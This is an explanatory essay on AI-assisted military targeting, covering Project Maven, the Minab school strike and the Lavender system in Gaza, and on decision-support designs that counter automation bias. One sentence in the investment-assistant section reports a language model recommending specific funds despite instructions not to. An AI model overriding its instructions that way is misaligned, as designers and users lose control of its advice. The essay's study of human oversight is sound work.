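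These problems can also occur without AI. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms-procurement office. George Tenet, its director, told Congress that reviewers could not catch the error because the databases they consulted did not contain the embassy's correct location. An intelligence officer had doubted the target and telephoned colleagues about it, but the strike went ahead. Maven adds volume. The CIA had nominated only this one target in Belgrade, while in Iran the US struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

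### An inquiry the public cannot read

Tenet publicly explained the bombing eleven weeks after it happened. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the military admitted its mistake within three weeks. The Air Force's inspector general presented his main findings in early November, but his full report was classified.

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible for the strike at Minab, according to the Los Angeles Times. The full investigation began in March and has been nearly complete for months, officials said. Yet in July President Trump suggested on Fox News that nobody would ever establish what had happened. In October the Pentagon still described the matter as under investigation. That month, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* relayed Bloomberg's report that senior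 officials intended to withhold the findings until after the elections. In late November, after the elections, Banner and Backbone still described the review as unreleased.

In June senators sought to block the defence secretary's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted the investigation (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). A House bill would require the Pentagon to send its final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion. According to The Straits Times, the Pentagon could delay that deadline by not declaring the report complete, and the public might never see the report the committee receives. The Senate's draft would also require the release of this and other civilian-harm investigations.

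The secrecy limits how far readers can rely on the leaks, because they can't check them against the report to see whether its findings were described fairly. Bloomberg's key sources were directly involved in the investigation, so they are much better placed than outside commentators. But they could share only some of what they knew, and readers can't tell what they left out. Officials may also prefer to blame software or staff cuts, just as a software company has reason to blame the data.

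Even the report may not establish what individual reviewers were thinking in February. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN's reporting. By then, the service members had probably learned what the missiles had hit, and no public account shows whether any reviewer recorded their reasons beforehand.

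### What Central Command changed

The military changed its procedures before publication. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess underlying intelligence, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command has added more public information to its targeting process and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

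These changes address the right problem, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. But Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school and an analyst removes the site from that day's list but nobody corrects the database, the warning will sit in a separate system and the database will still have the wrong classification for the next operation.

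The new check may also lead reviewers to relax. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 planned targets have outdated classifications, and that reviewers without software would catch half of them, so that ten get through. Now add software that catches 40% of the outdated entries, which leaves 12. If the reviewers come to trust the software and catch only one in ten of the rest,

12 × 0.9 = 10.8

outdated entries get through, slightly more than before. If the software catches 80%, only 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 get through, even with equally careless reviewers. The numbers are invented, but they show why Central Command needs to measure both rates. It could plant a few known errors among old targets and record what the software flags and what people notice by themselves.

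### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The best-known claim about how little time people spend on an AI system's recommendations concerns Israel's campaign in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

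Staff manually checked several hundred of Lavender's results and judged about 90% of them correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked mainly that the target was a man, because a woman on the list had to be an error.

This check could correct very little. If 100 of the 1,000 people on the list are not militants, and ten of those 100 are women (an invented share), the officer removes those ten. The remaining 990 names now have a human approval beside them, but 90 are still there by mistake, so the error rate has fallen only from 10% to 9.1%.

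The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The two sides contradict each other on what Lavender does, but both could be right about the checks, because the rules could require an independent examination while officers under pressure spent 20 seconds on it. Logs of what each analyst opened, and for how long, could show what usually happened, but the military has not published any.

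In the experiment, Israeli personnel were more reluctant to approve strikes based on AI than on human intelligence, but they could decide for themselves how far to trust the information. Abraham's officers described a wartime policy that already determined this, which may explain why their reports differ from the experiment's result. Personal attitudes also vary. One of the six said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before.

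The accounts of six people who chose to speak to a journalist make it likely that such approvals happened, especially where the accounts agree, but they don't show how common the approvals were. The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of his own practice.

### AI that nobody mentioned at the time

The public learned of the AI's involvement in other strikes only years later. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

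The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. To judge the attack, an investigator would need to know what information reached the commander. Detecting a vehicle does not establish who is in it. Somebody decided that this vehicle was hostile, and the grounds for that decision matter more than the detection.

Shabibi also reports Airwars data on strikes in Somalia, with the figures given in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). In the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017, Airwars documented 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths. In the following two years, it documented 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths. The minimum number of deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52.

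That is evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer, but it doesn't show that Maven made them more dangerous. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had designated part of the country an area of active hostilities, and the military loosened its targeting rules and moved approval further down the chain of command. To separate Maven's effect from the effects of these changes, investigators would need to know which strikes used AI, and the Pentagon rarely discloses that.

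Leaks cannot fill this gap, because they are not a random sample. Journalists hear about a strike when it kills civilians and someone is willing to talk. If an officer rejects Maven's recommendation and a family survives, people outside the headquarters may not know that anything happened. Minab, Barisha and the Lavender interviews can show how records and checks fail, but they can't show how often AI-assisted targeting fails.

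### Who decided, and who keeps count

Former senior officers tend to point to the person in command when asked about AI. Karen Gibson, once Central Command's director of intelligence, said in March that a commander would ultimately be held responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer". David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab, EconoTimes reports. This was his own assessment, but nothing in Bloomberg's account contradicts it. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, was more worried about what happens before that decision. He told Albergotti that staff could rely too much on machine outputs and cut short "critical human review".

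Witnesses took up that concern in September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told lawmakers that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control, Military Times reports. She wanted tests, under realistic time pressure, of whether operators can interrupt a system and whether others can trace its decisions. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warned against blaming AI for every problem, since it can also help verify intelligence and detect changes in images.

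The commission opened with an older case, from Kirkuk in 2004. The American squad leader Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A log of that encounter might have recorded the gun, the shots and the order to hold fire, but only Ellison could explain why he gave that order.

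Feldstein asked how far the Pentagon was collecting data and verifying the accuracy of its targets across thousands of strikes. A May 2026 review by the Pentagon's inspector general, which Military Times summarises, gives little reason for confidence. It found that the department had lost or reassigned staff who worked on civilian harm, that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting, and that funding for a platform to manage civilian-harm data had ended. Without such data, the Pentagon would struggle to compare what reviewers believed about a building with what the missiles hit. It could still discipline an officer for an individual strike, but would be unlikely to learn whether other targets on the list had the same mistake.

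## Decision support that keeps people reasoning: designs and their tests

After the strike on the school in Minab, Central Command gave its reviewers software that flags doubtful intelligence, but the reviewers still have to think about the targets it doesn't flag. Researchers have tried to keep people reasoning by changing when they see an AI system's output, what the output contains and what they must explain afterwards.

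### A view before the AI output

The simplest design hides the AI's output until the user has recorded a view, as in the fuller version of the warehouse record. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes this for accountants, who would enter an estimate, the main evidence for it and their confidence from 0 to 100% before the language model's panel opens. The confidence figure is worth copying because it can reveal the AI's influence even when the user's answer stays the same. If the officer goes from 60% to 90% sure of "depot" after reading the summary, the summary has probably influenced her. The paper leaves open whether the step would reduce harmful reliance on AI or make people stick to a mistaken first view.

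Having people decide before they see advice is a well-established way to detect the advice's influence. Of the studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), 90% do this, because researchers can't count changes of mind without a first answer. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), medical practitioners estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates with AI help, they dropped their own assessment and sided with the AI on whether the share was above 25%. They corrected an error 29 times and gave up a right answer 38 times. If the study had recorded only the final estimates, those 38 would have looked like ordinary human mistakes.

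It is less clear that deciding first improves decisions. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier experiments and reports that deciding first made people rely less on wrong advice. But radiologists who decided first were also less likely to use the AI's advice when the AI was more accurate than they were.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) avoids this problem by not giving people the advice at all. A person and an AI system each judge the case alone, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Suppose the software is right about 90% of buildings and each officer about 80%, and that their errors are unrelated. The first officer and the software are both right in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of cases and disagree in 26%. The share of correct classifications is then

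0.72 + 0.26 × 0.8 = 0.928, or about 93%.

That is better than the software or either officer alone, and the second officer is needed for only about a quarter of the buildings. But the gain depends on the software and the officers making unrelated errors. If all three rely on the same outdated database entry, they will give the same wrong answer.

The officer's first view should also stay hidden from the software until it has produced its output. The title of *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) indicates that what a user tells an AI system can make its advice better or worse. If the officer types "probably a depot" and the software agrees, its answer is not an independent second opinion.

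### Steps that interrupt acceptance

*Cognitive forcing* means adding a step that stops people from accepting a suggestion automatically. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists, pause before a diagnosis or have to name an alternative. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such steps with 199 people choosing ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. One step required participants to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third made them click to request it.

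These steps reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation at once, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing steps did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. A forced pause gives the officer time to think but doesn't make her think about the case, whereas a question such as "What would you expect to see if this were a food store?" at least requires an answer about the warehouse.

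Designers can also discourage thinking by making disagreement harder than agreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. *SimClinician* (2025), a prototype for psychologists, lets the user accept the AI's assessment with one click but asks for an additional attestation if the user overrides it. This extra step is meant to prevent impulsive changes, but it also gives users an incentive to agree. Solozobov's schema creates the same incentive by requiring a written reason only when somebody overrides a model's output. Asking for one sentence of reasons whether the user accepts or overrides the output would remove it.

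### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed dropping the recommendation. His *evaluative AI* may rule out unlikely options, and then gives evidence for and against whichever hypothesis the user wants to examine. In the warehouse case, it would show the night deliveries as evidence for "depot" and the aid agency's list as evidence against it, then do the same for "food store".

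Le and colleagues tested a version of this with 302 members of the public, who judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. The AI was wrong about half of the houses.

| | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence for the AI's answer, answer hidden | Evidence for every price, no recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
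| Chose a different answer when the AI was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Average time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Showing evidence for every price greatly reduced agreement with wrong answers, at the cost of somewhat more disagreement with right ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right about 90 of 100 buildings and people behave as in the experiment, the expected number of errors from following wrong advice or departing from right advice is

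with a recommendation: 10 × 0.739 + 90 × 0.178 = 23.4

with evidence for every option: 10 × 0.533 + 90 × 0.244 = 27.3.

At these rates, the evidence design leads to fewer such errors only if the AI is right less than about 76% of the time. This calculation is a reason to measure the software's accuracy before choosing a design, although people might rely more on a system they knew to be accurate, and a headquarters would care more about some errors than others. Evidence can also mislead people when there is no recommendation. For one house, it pointed strongly to the wrong price, and everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose that price.

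Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from offering people evidence for and against. He asked 375 people in Germany to use 20 personal characteristics to estimate how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income. Participants who could open the evidence made the least accurate estimates on average, and those who received only a recommendation made the most accurate, though the differences could be due to chance.

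His most important result for decision records came from asking participants afterwards how they had decided. Of those without AI help, 92% mentioned at least one of the 20 characteristics, compared with 51% to 66% in the groups with AI. The average number mentioned was 3.1 without AI and between 1.6 and 2.0 with it. People with AI help may have thought less about the facts, or they may have written about the AI instead, as around half of them did. Either way, a reader would learn less from their accounts about the person whose income they had estimated. A form could counter this with questions about which report mattered most to the officer and which one supported a different decision.

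Such forms can quickly become routine. Only 57 of the 91 people in Kornowicz's evaluative AI group opened evidence in every round. Most participants clicked on one side within seconds of the other, and after the first of the four tasks they clicked sooner. They may have learned where the buttons were, but an officer on her thousandth warehouse may open both lists just to clear the screen. The headquarters should therefore require only a few fields and check whether the answers differ from case to case.

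### Hidden shifts and the cost of time

Two designs can produce the same accuracy but different mistakes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Accuracy was similar with and without AI help, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence before they answered "yes". People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much as those without AI.

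The study uses signal detection theory, which separates skill from caution. Let H be the share of real depots that an officer classifies as depots, and F the share of food stores that she wrongly classifies as depots. Z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) measures how well she tells depots from food stores, and

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)] measures how much evidence she demands before saying "depot".

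An officer who recognises 69 of 100 depots and misclassifies 31 of 100 food stores has d′ = 1 and c = 0. In the experiment, recommendations with explanations lowered c by 0.34. With the same shift, she would recognise 80 depots but misclassify 44 food stores, 13 more than before. Her overall accuracy would barely change, from 69% to 68%.

Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias", but participants without recommendations were very reluctant to say "yes", so the recommendations moved people towards a neutral standard. Whether that is harmful depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. In targeting, wrongly identifying a site as a depot can lead to civilian deaths. They also report that expertise gave no protection, but their participants were recruited online and happened to know more or less about the puzzles.

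Exploring the evidence took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, about 20 seconds longer than the 28.9 with a plain recommendation. In the army exercises with Maven, staff had about 72 seconds per target decision, and another 20 seconds would cut 1,000 decisions an hour to about 780. Spending five extra minutes on one target in 20 would take a quarter less staff time than adding 20 seconds to every target. A headquarters could reserve the extra minutes for buildings with old entries or signs of civilian use.

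A soldier under fire cannot stop to fill in a form, and a mobile rocket launcher may move before a second officer has read the file. But many buildings are on target lists for months or years, so someone can examine them before fighting starts. More time does not guarantee better judgement, though. The tissue-sample study found no significant effect of time pressure, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) suggests that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task.

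### AI that comments on the user's reasons

In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked users to write down their plan and reasons. A language model then returned the text with comments inserted in bold that pointed out risks or gaps. The 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, managed an imaginary investment portfolio with this assistant in one round and with an assistant that recommended funds in another.

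Participants took about twice as long with the commenting assistant (17.5 minutes compared with 8.6), and spent 8.4 of the 17.5 minutes writing. After they learned how their investments had done, 67% were satisfied with the decisions they had made with the commenting assistant, compared with 43% for the recommending assistant. But more had felt confident with the recommendations (86% compared with 67%), and more had gained new insights from them. Participants were evenly split on which assistant they preferred overall. The group was small and the researchers ran no significance tests, so the study shows that the method is workable but slow. It does not show that the method produces better decisions.

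The method is useful for decision records because the officer sets out her reasoning as part of the work. The file would contain her argument, the AI's comments and whatever she changed in response. If the comments included the question "What if the aid agency still uses the building?", a reader could see how she answered. The software would need monitoring, however, because in early trials the model sometimes recommended particular funds despite instructions not to.

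The officer could still have another chatbot write her argument, just as some asylum caseworkers used unapproved tools. Software that detects AI writing would be a poor basis for discipline, since it can flag text that people wrote themselves. It would be better to accept rough notes and occasionally ask an officer to explain a recent decision without the file. A fluent paragraph that she can't explain would be a warning sign, though people also forget the details of decisions they made carefully.

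### Explanations and links to sources

There is only weak evidence that explanations reduce blind trust, though they are often used for that purpose. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study for the US military research agency DARPA, in which 263 people without medical training chose which casualties to treat first, then rated their trust in an automated decision-maker that faced similar choices. The decision-maker showed its explanations by default, hid them behind a button or gave none.

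Trust was about the same whether explanations appeared by default or on request (odds ratio 0.94, p = .82). It was lower without explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.64, p = .10). The odds of a higher trust rating were almost twice as high when the machine's choice matched the participant's.

Smith and colleagues' study doesn't establish whether explanations matter more to people who agree with the software or to people who disagree with it. They conclude that explanations mattered most to people who already agreed, but their estimates show a larger difference among people who disagreed. Without explanations, the odds of higher trust were 0.64 times as high as with them among people who disagreed, and 0.64 × 1.41 = 0.90 times as high among people who agreed. The difference between the two groups is not significant. The study also measured only trust,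 and an officer may trust the software because it agrees with her even when both are wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) used a better measure, the rate at which participants followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice. Explanations raised this rate from 61.8% to 63.9%, and adding separate advice for each type of data raised it to 66.9%. The gains came from participants following the AI more often, and they did not get better at telling good advice from bad.

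The title of *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) suggests that seeing a model's reasoning may even make people neglect what only they know. For example, the officer might know that local traders unload at night because of the heat, but disregard this after reading a persuasive account of weapons smuggling.

Explanations seem to help when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. These results indirectly support linking each sentence of a summary to its source. With these links, the officer could check "several sources report weapons" by opening three passages instead of reading five reports.

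The links have to be accurate, though. In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang examined four AI search engines and found that about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to. Those systems are old, but the same problem could occur in newer ones, so a headquarters should test its own. Links also can't reveal what a summary leaves out, so the software should list the sources that the summary did not use. In the warehouse case, this would have shown the officer the aid agency's list.

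Long files would produce long lists of unused passages, so the headquarters would also need to test what its software tends to miss. *ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) proposes a method for AI-assisted literature reviews in which researchers choose a small set of studies that any good search must find, and reject an AI-written search that misses them. The headquarters could test its software in the same way, using old files that contain known evidence of civilian use.

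### Answering for how one decided

Telling people that they will have to justify a decision can make them think harder, but the effect depends on what they must justify. Under *process accountability*, a superior asks how the officer weighed the reports and what she checked, whereas *outcome accountability* means asking whether the building was a depot. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people who expected to justify how they made their decisions were less inclined to keep investing in a failing product.

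Later research found limits to this advantage. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), process accountability improved judgement when each clue could be weighed separately, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on another. Some of the clues in the warehouse task depend on others in this way. Night deliveries, for example, are suspicious if the roads are safe by day, but not if aircraft attack lorries in daylight.

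*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) followed more than 1,000 people who forecast world events over ten months. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their method, and the gap grew over time. But those who answered for their method shared knowledge more effectively, which helped others make accurate forecasts. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only for their method, and shared knowledge better than those who answered only for their accuracy. Forecasters regularly learn whether they were right, but a headquarters may never learn what a building contained. So it can review an officer's method soon after a decision, but should judge her results over many buildings.

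Accountability can also make people defensive. In an interview with Beck (2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that only carefully designed forms of it make people more self-critical. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability works best when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that is well informed, cares about accuracy, and has views they don't know. An officer who first hears of a review after a disastrous strike is in almost the opposite position, because she has already committed herself and can guess what the investigators would like to read.

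A headquarters could reduce defensive writing by announcing reviews in advance, keeping them separate from discipline and treating a recorded doubt as good work. Some risk to the officer would remain. If she writes that the aid agency's list worries her and then approves the classification, a prosecutor could use her note to show that she knew of the danger. The note could also help her, since the Rendulic judgment protects commanders who considered the information before them. She needs to know about both possibilities before she writes.

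Some evidence suggests that accountability reduces automation bias. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000, participants who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation bias errors. That experiment long predates language models, but newer evidence may come from *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered trial that runs until December 2027. The trial varies whether people are accountable for an AI tool's errors when they forecast demand for a product. Its results will bear on accountability for outcomes but may not show whether written reasons help.

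### Short tasks and lay participants

Most of these tests used members of the public and lasted less than an hour, so they may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many experiments reporting automation bias used online workers who had no stake in the task. Three studies that gave experts realistic work found much weaker evidence of the bias, and four that found none also used experts on suitable tasks.

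Short experiments also give complacency no time to develop, and no test described here measured whether a design still worked after months of use at a military headquarters. The designs are therefore good candidates for trials, and a headquarters that adopts one should keep comparing it with its previous procedure.

### Design principles

The evidence supports some of the following principles more strongly than others. The fields are those of the warehouse record, except for the review record, which reviewers would add later.

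| Principle | Failure it addresses | Support | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a view and confidence before showing AI output | The recommendation becomes the starting point | Strong for detecting influence, mixed for improving decisions | View before AI output |
| Ask for equally short reasons for accepting and rejecting advice | Agreement takes less work than disagreement | Moderate for the effect of effort, none direct for equal reasons | Reasons |
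| Show evidence for each serious option | People look only for support for the recommendation | Mixed: Le and colleagues found a benefit, Kornowicz did not | AI output shown |
| Link summary sentences to passages and list unused sources | Checking takes too long, and omissions stay hidden | Indirect | AI output shown; sources opened |
| Preserve dissent in the dissenter's own words | Doubts disappear before the final decision | Weak: investigated cases, no experiment | Dissent |
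| Announce in advance how reviewers will judge the reasoning | People write to defend themselves | Moderate, mostly from research without AI | Reasons; doubts and conditions |
| Review a random sample and add the outcome where known | Entries become routine, and nobody learns from them | Indirect | Later review record |

Summarising tends to remove dissent, so only the analyst who wrote an objection should be able to edit or withdraw it, and it should stay attached to the classification when the file goes to another headquarters. The officer should answer the objection in a sentence. The record should also name the people she consulted, because an empty dissent field could otherwise mean either that everyone agreed or that nobody was asked.

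Reviewers can't read every record, but a modest random sample can reveal a common fault. If 5% of a large set of records contain reasons that don't match the evidence, and reviewers would recognise them, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 60 is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95%.

The sample must include refusals and decisions that turned out well, or reviewers will learn only what precedes bad outcomes. Reviewers should also compare the written reasons with the log of opened sources and add a few test cases with known errors, to help them distinguish an officer who writes briefly from one who no longer checks.

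Secrecy is a good reason to limit who can read these records, but someone from outside should still review them. An inspector with a security clearance and no role in the chain of command could choose which records to sample and publish, without naming any targets, how many had missing reasons or ignored dissent. The public would have to trust those figures, but would still know more than it does now.

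### What to leave to people alone

Supporters of redesigned oversight argue that telling people to be vigilant is not enough if the work makes vigilance unrealistic. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* calls for tests of whether users can examine outputs under time pressure, still notice errors after repeated exposure, and override the system in practice. This standard is sensible because a headquarters can measure all three. If officers miss most of the errors planted in a test, the headquarters should change the workload or the design before blaming them.

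Others would leave some judgements entirely to people. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) proposes a weaker rule for some decisions, under which an identified and authorised person must perform a recorded act before anything is released. AI material may inform that person only as labelled advice, and only once the organisation has an approved process for such decisions. The paper acknowledges that human authority does not make a decision correct.

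The case for going further is strongest when the question is whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Analysts can later find out whether a building held rockets, but they have no comparable way to find out how many civilian deaths destroying the rockets would have justified. Nobody can therefore establish that a system gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the officer would have no basis for deciding how much weight to give its recommendation. A recommendation could also make a commander feel less responsible for a choice that the law expects a person to make.

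A complete ban on AI at this stage would also have a drawback, because software might notice a school that every reviewer has missed. Human review can fail without AI, as it did before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A headquarters could have the software supply facts and objections about civilian harm, but not a score or a recommendation to strike. This might make commanders too cautious in some cases, so it would need testing like the other designs. If the software flagged that a warehouse might hold food, the commander would still have to decide whether to strike and write down why.
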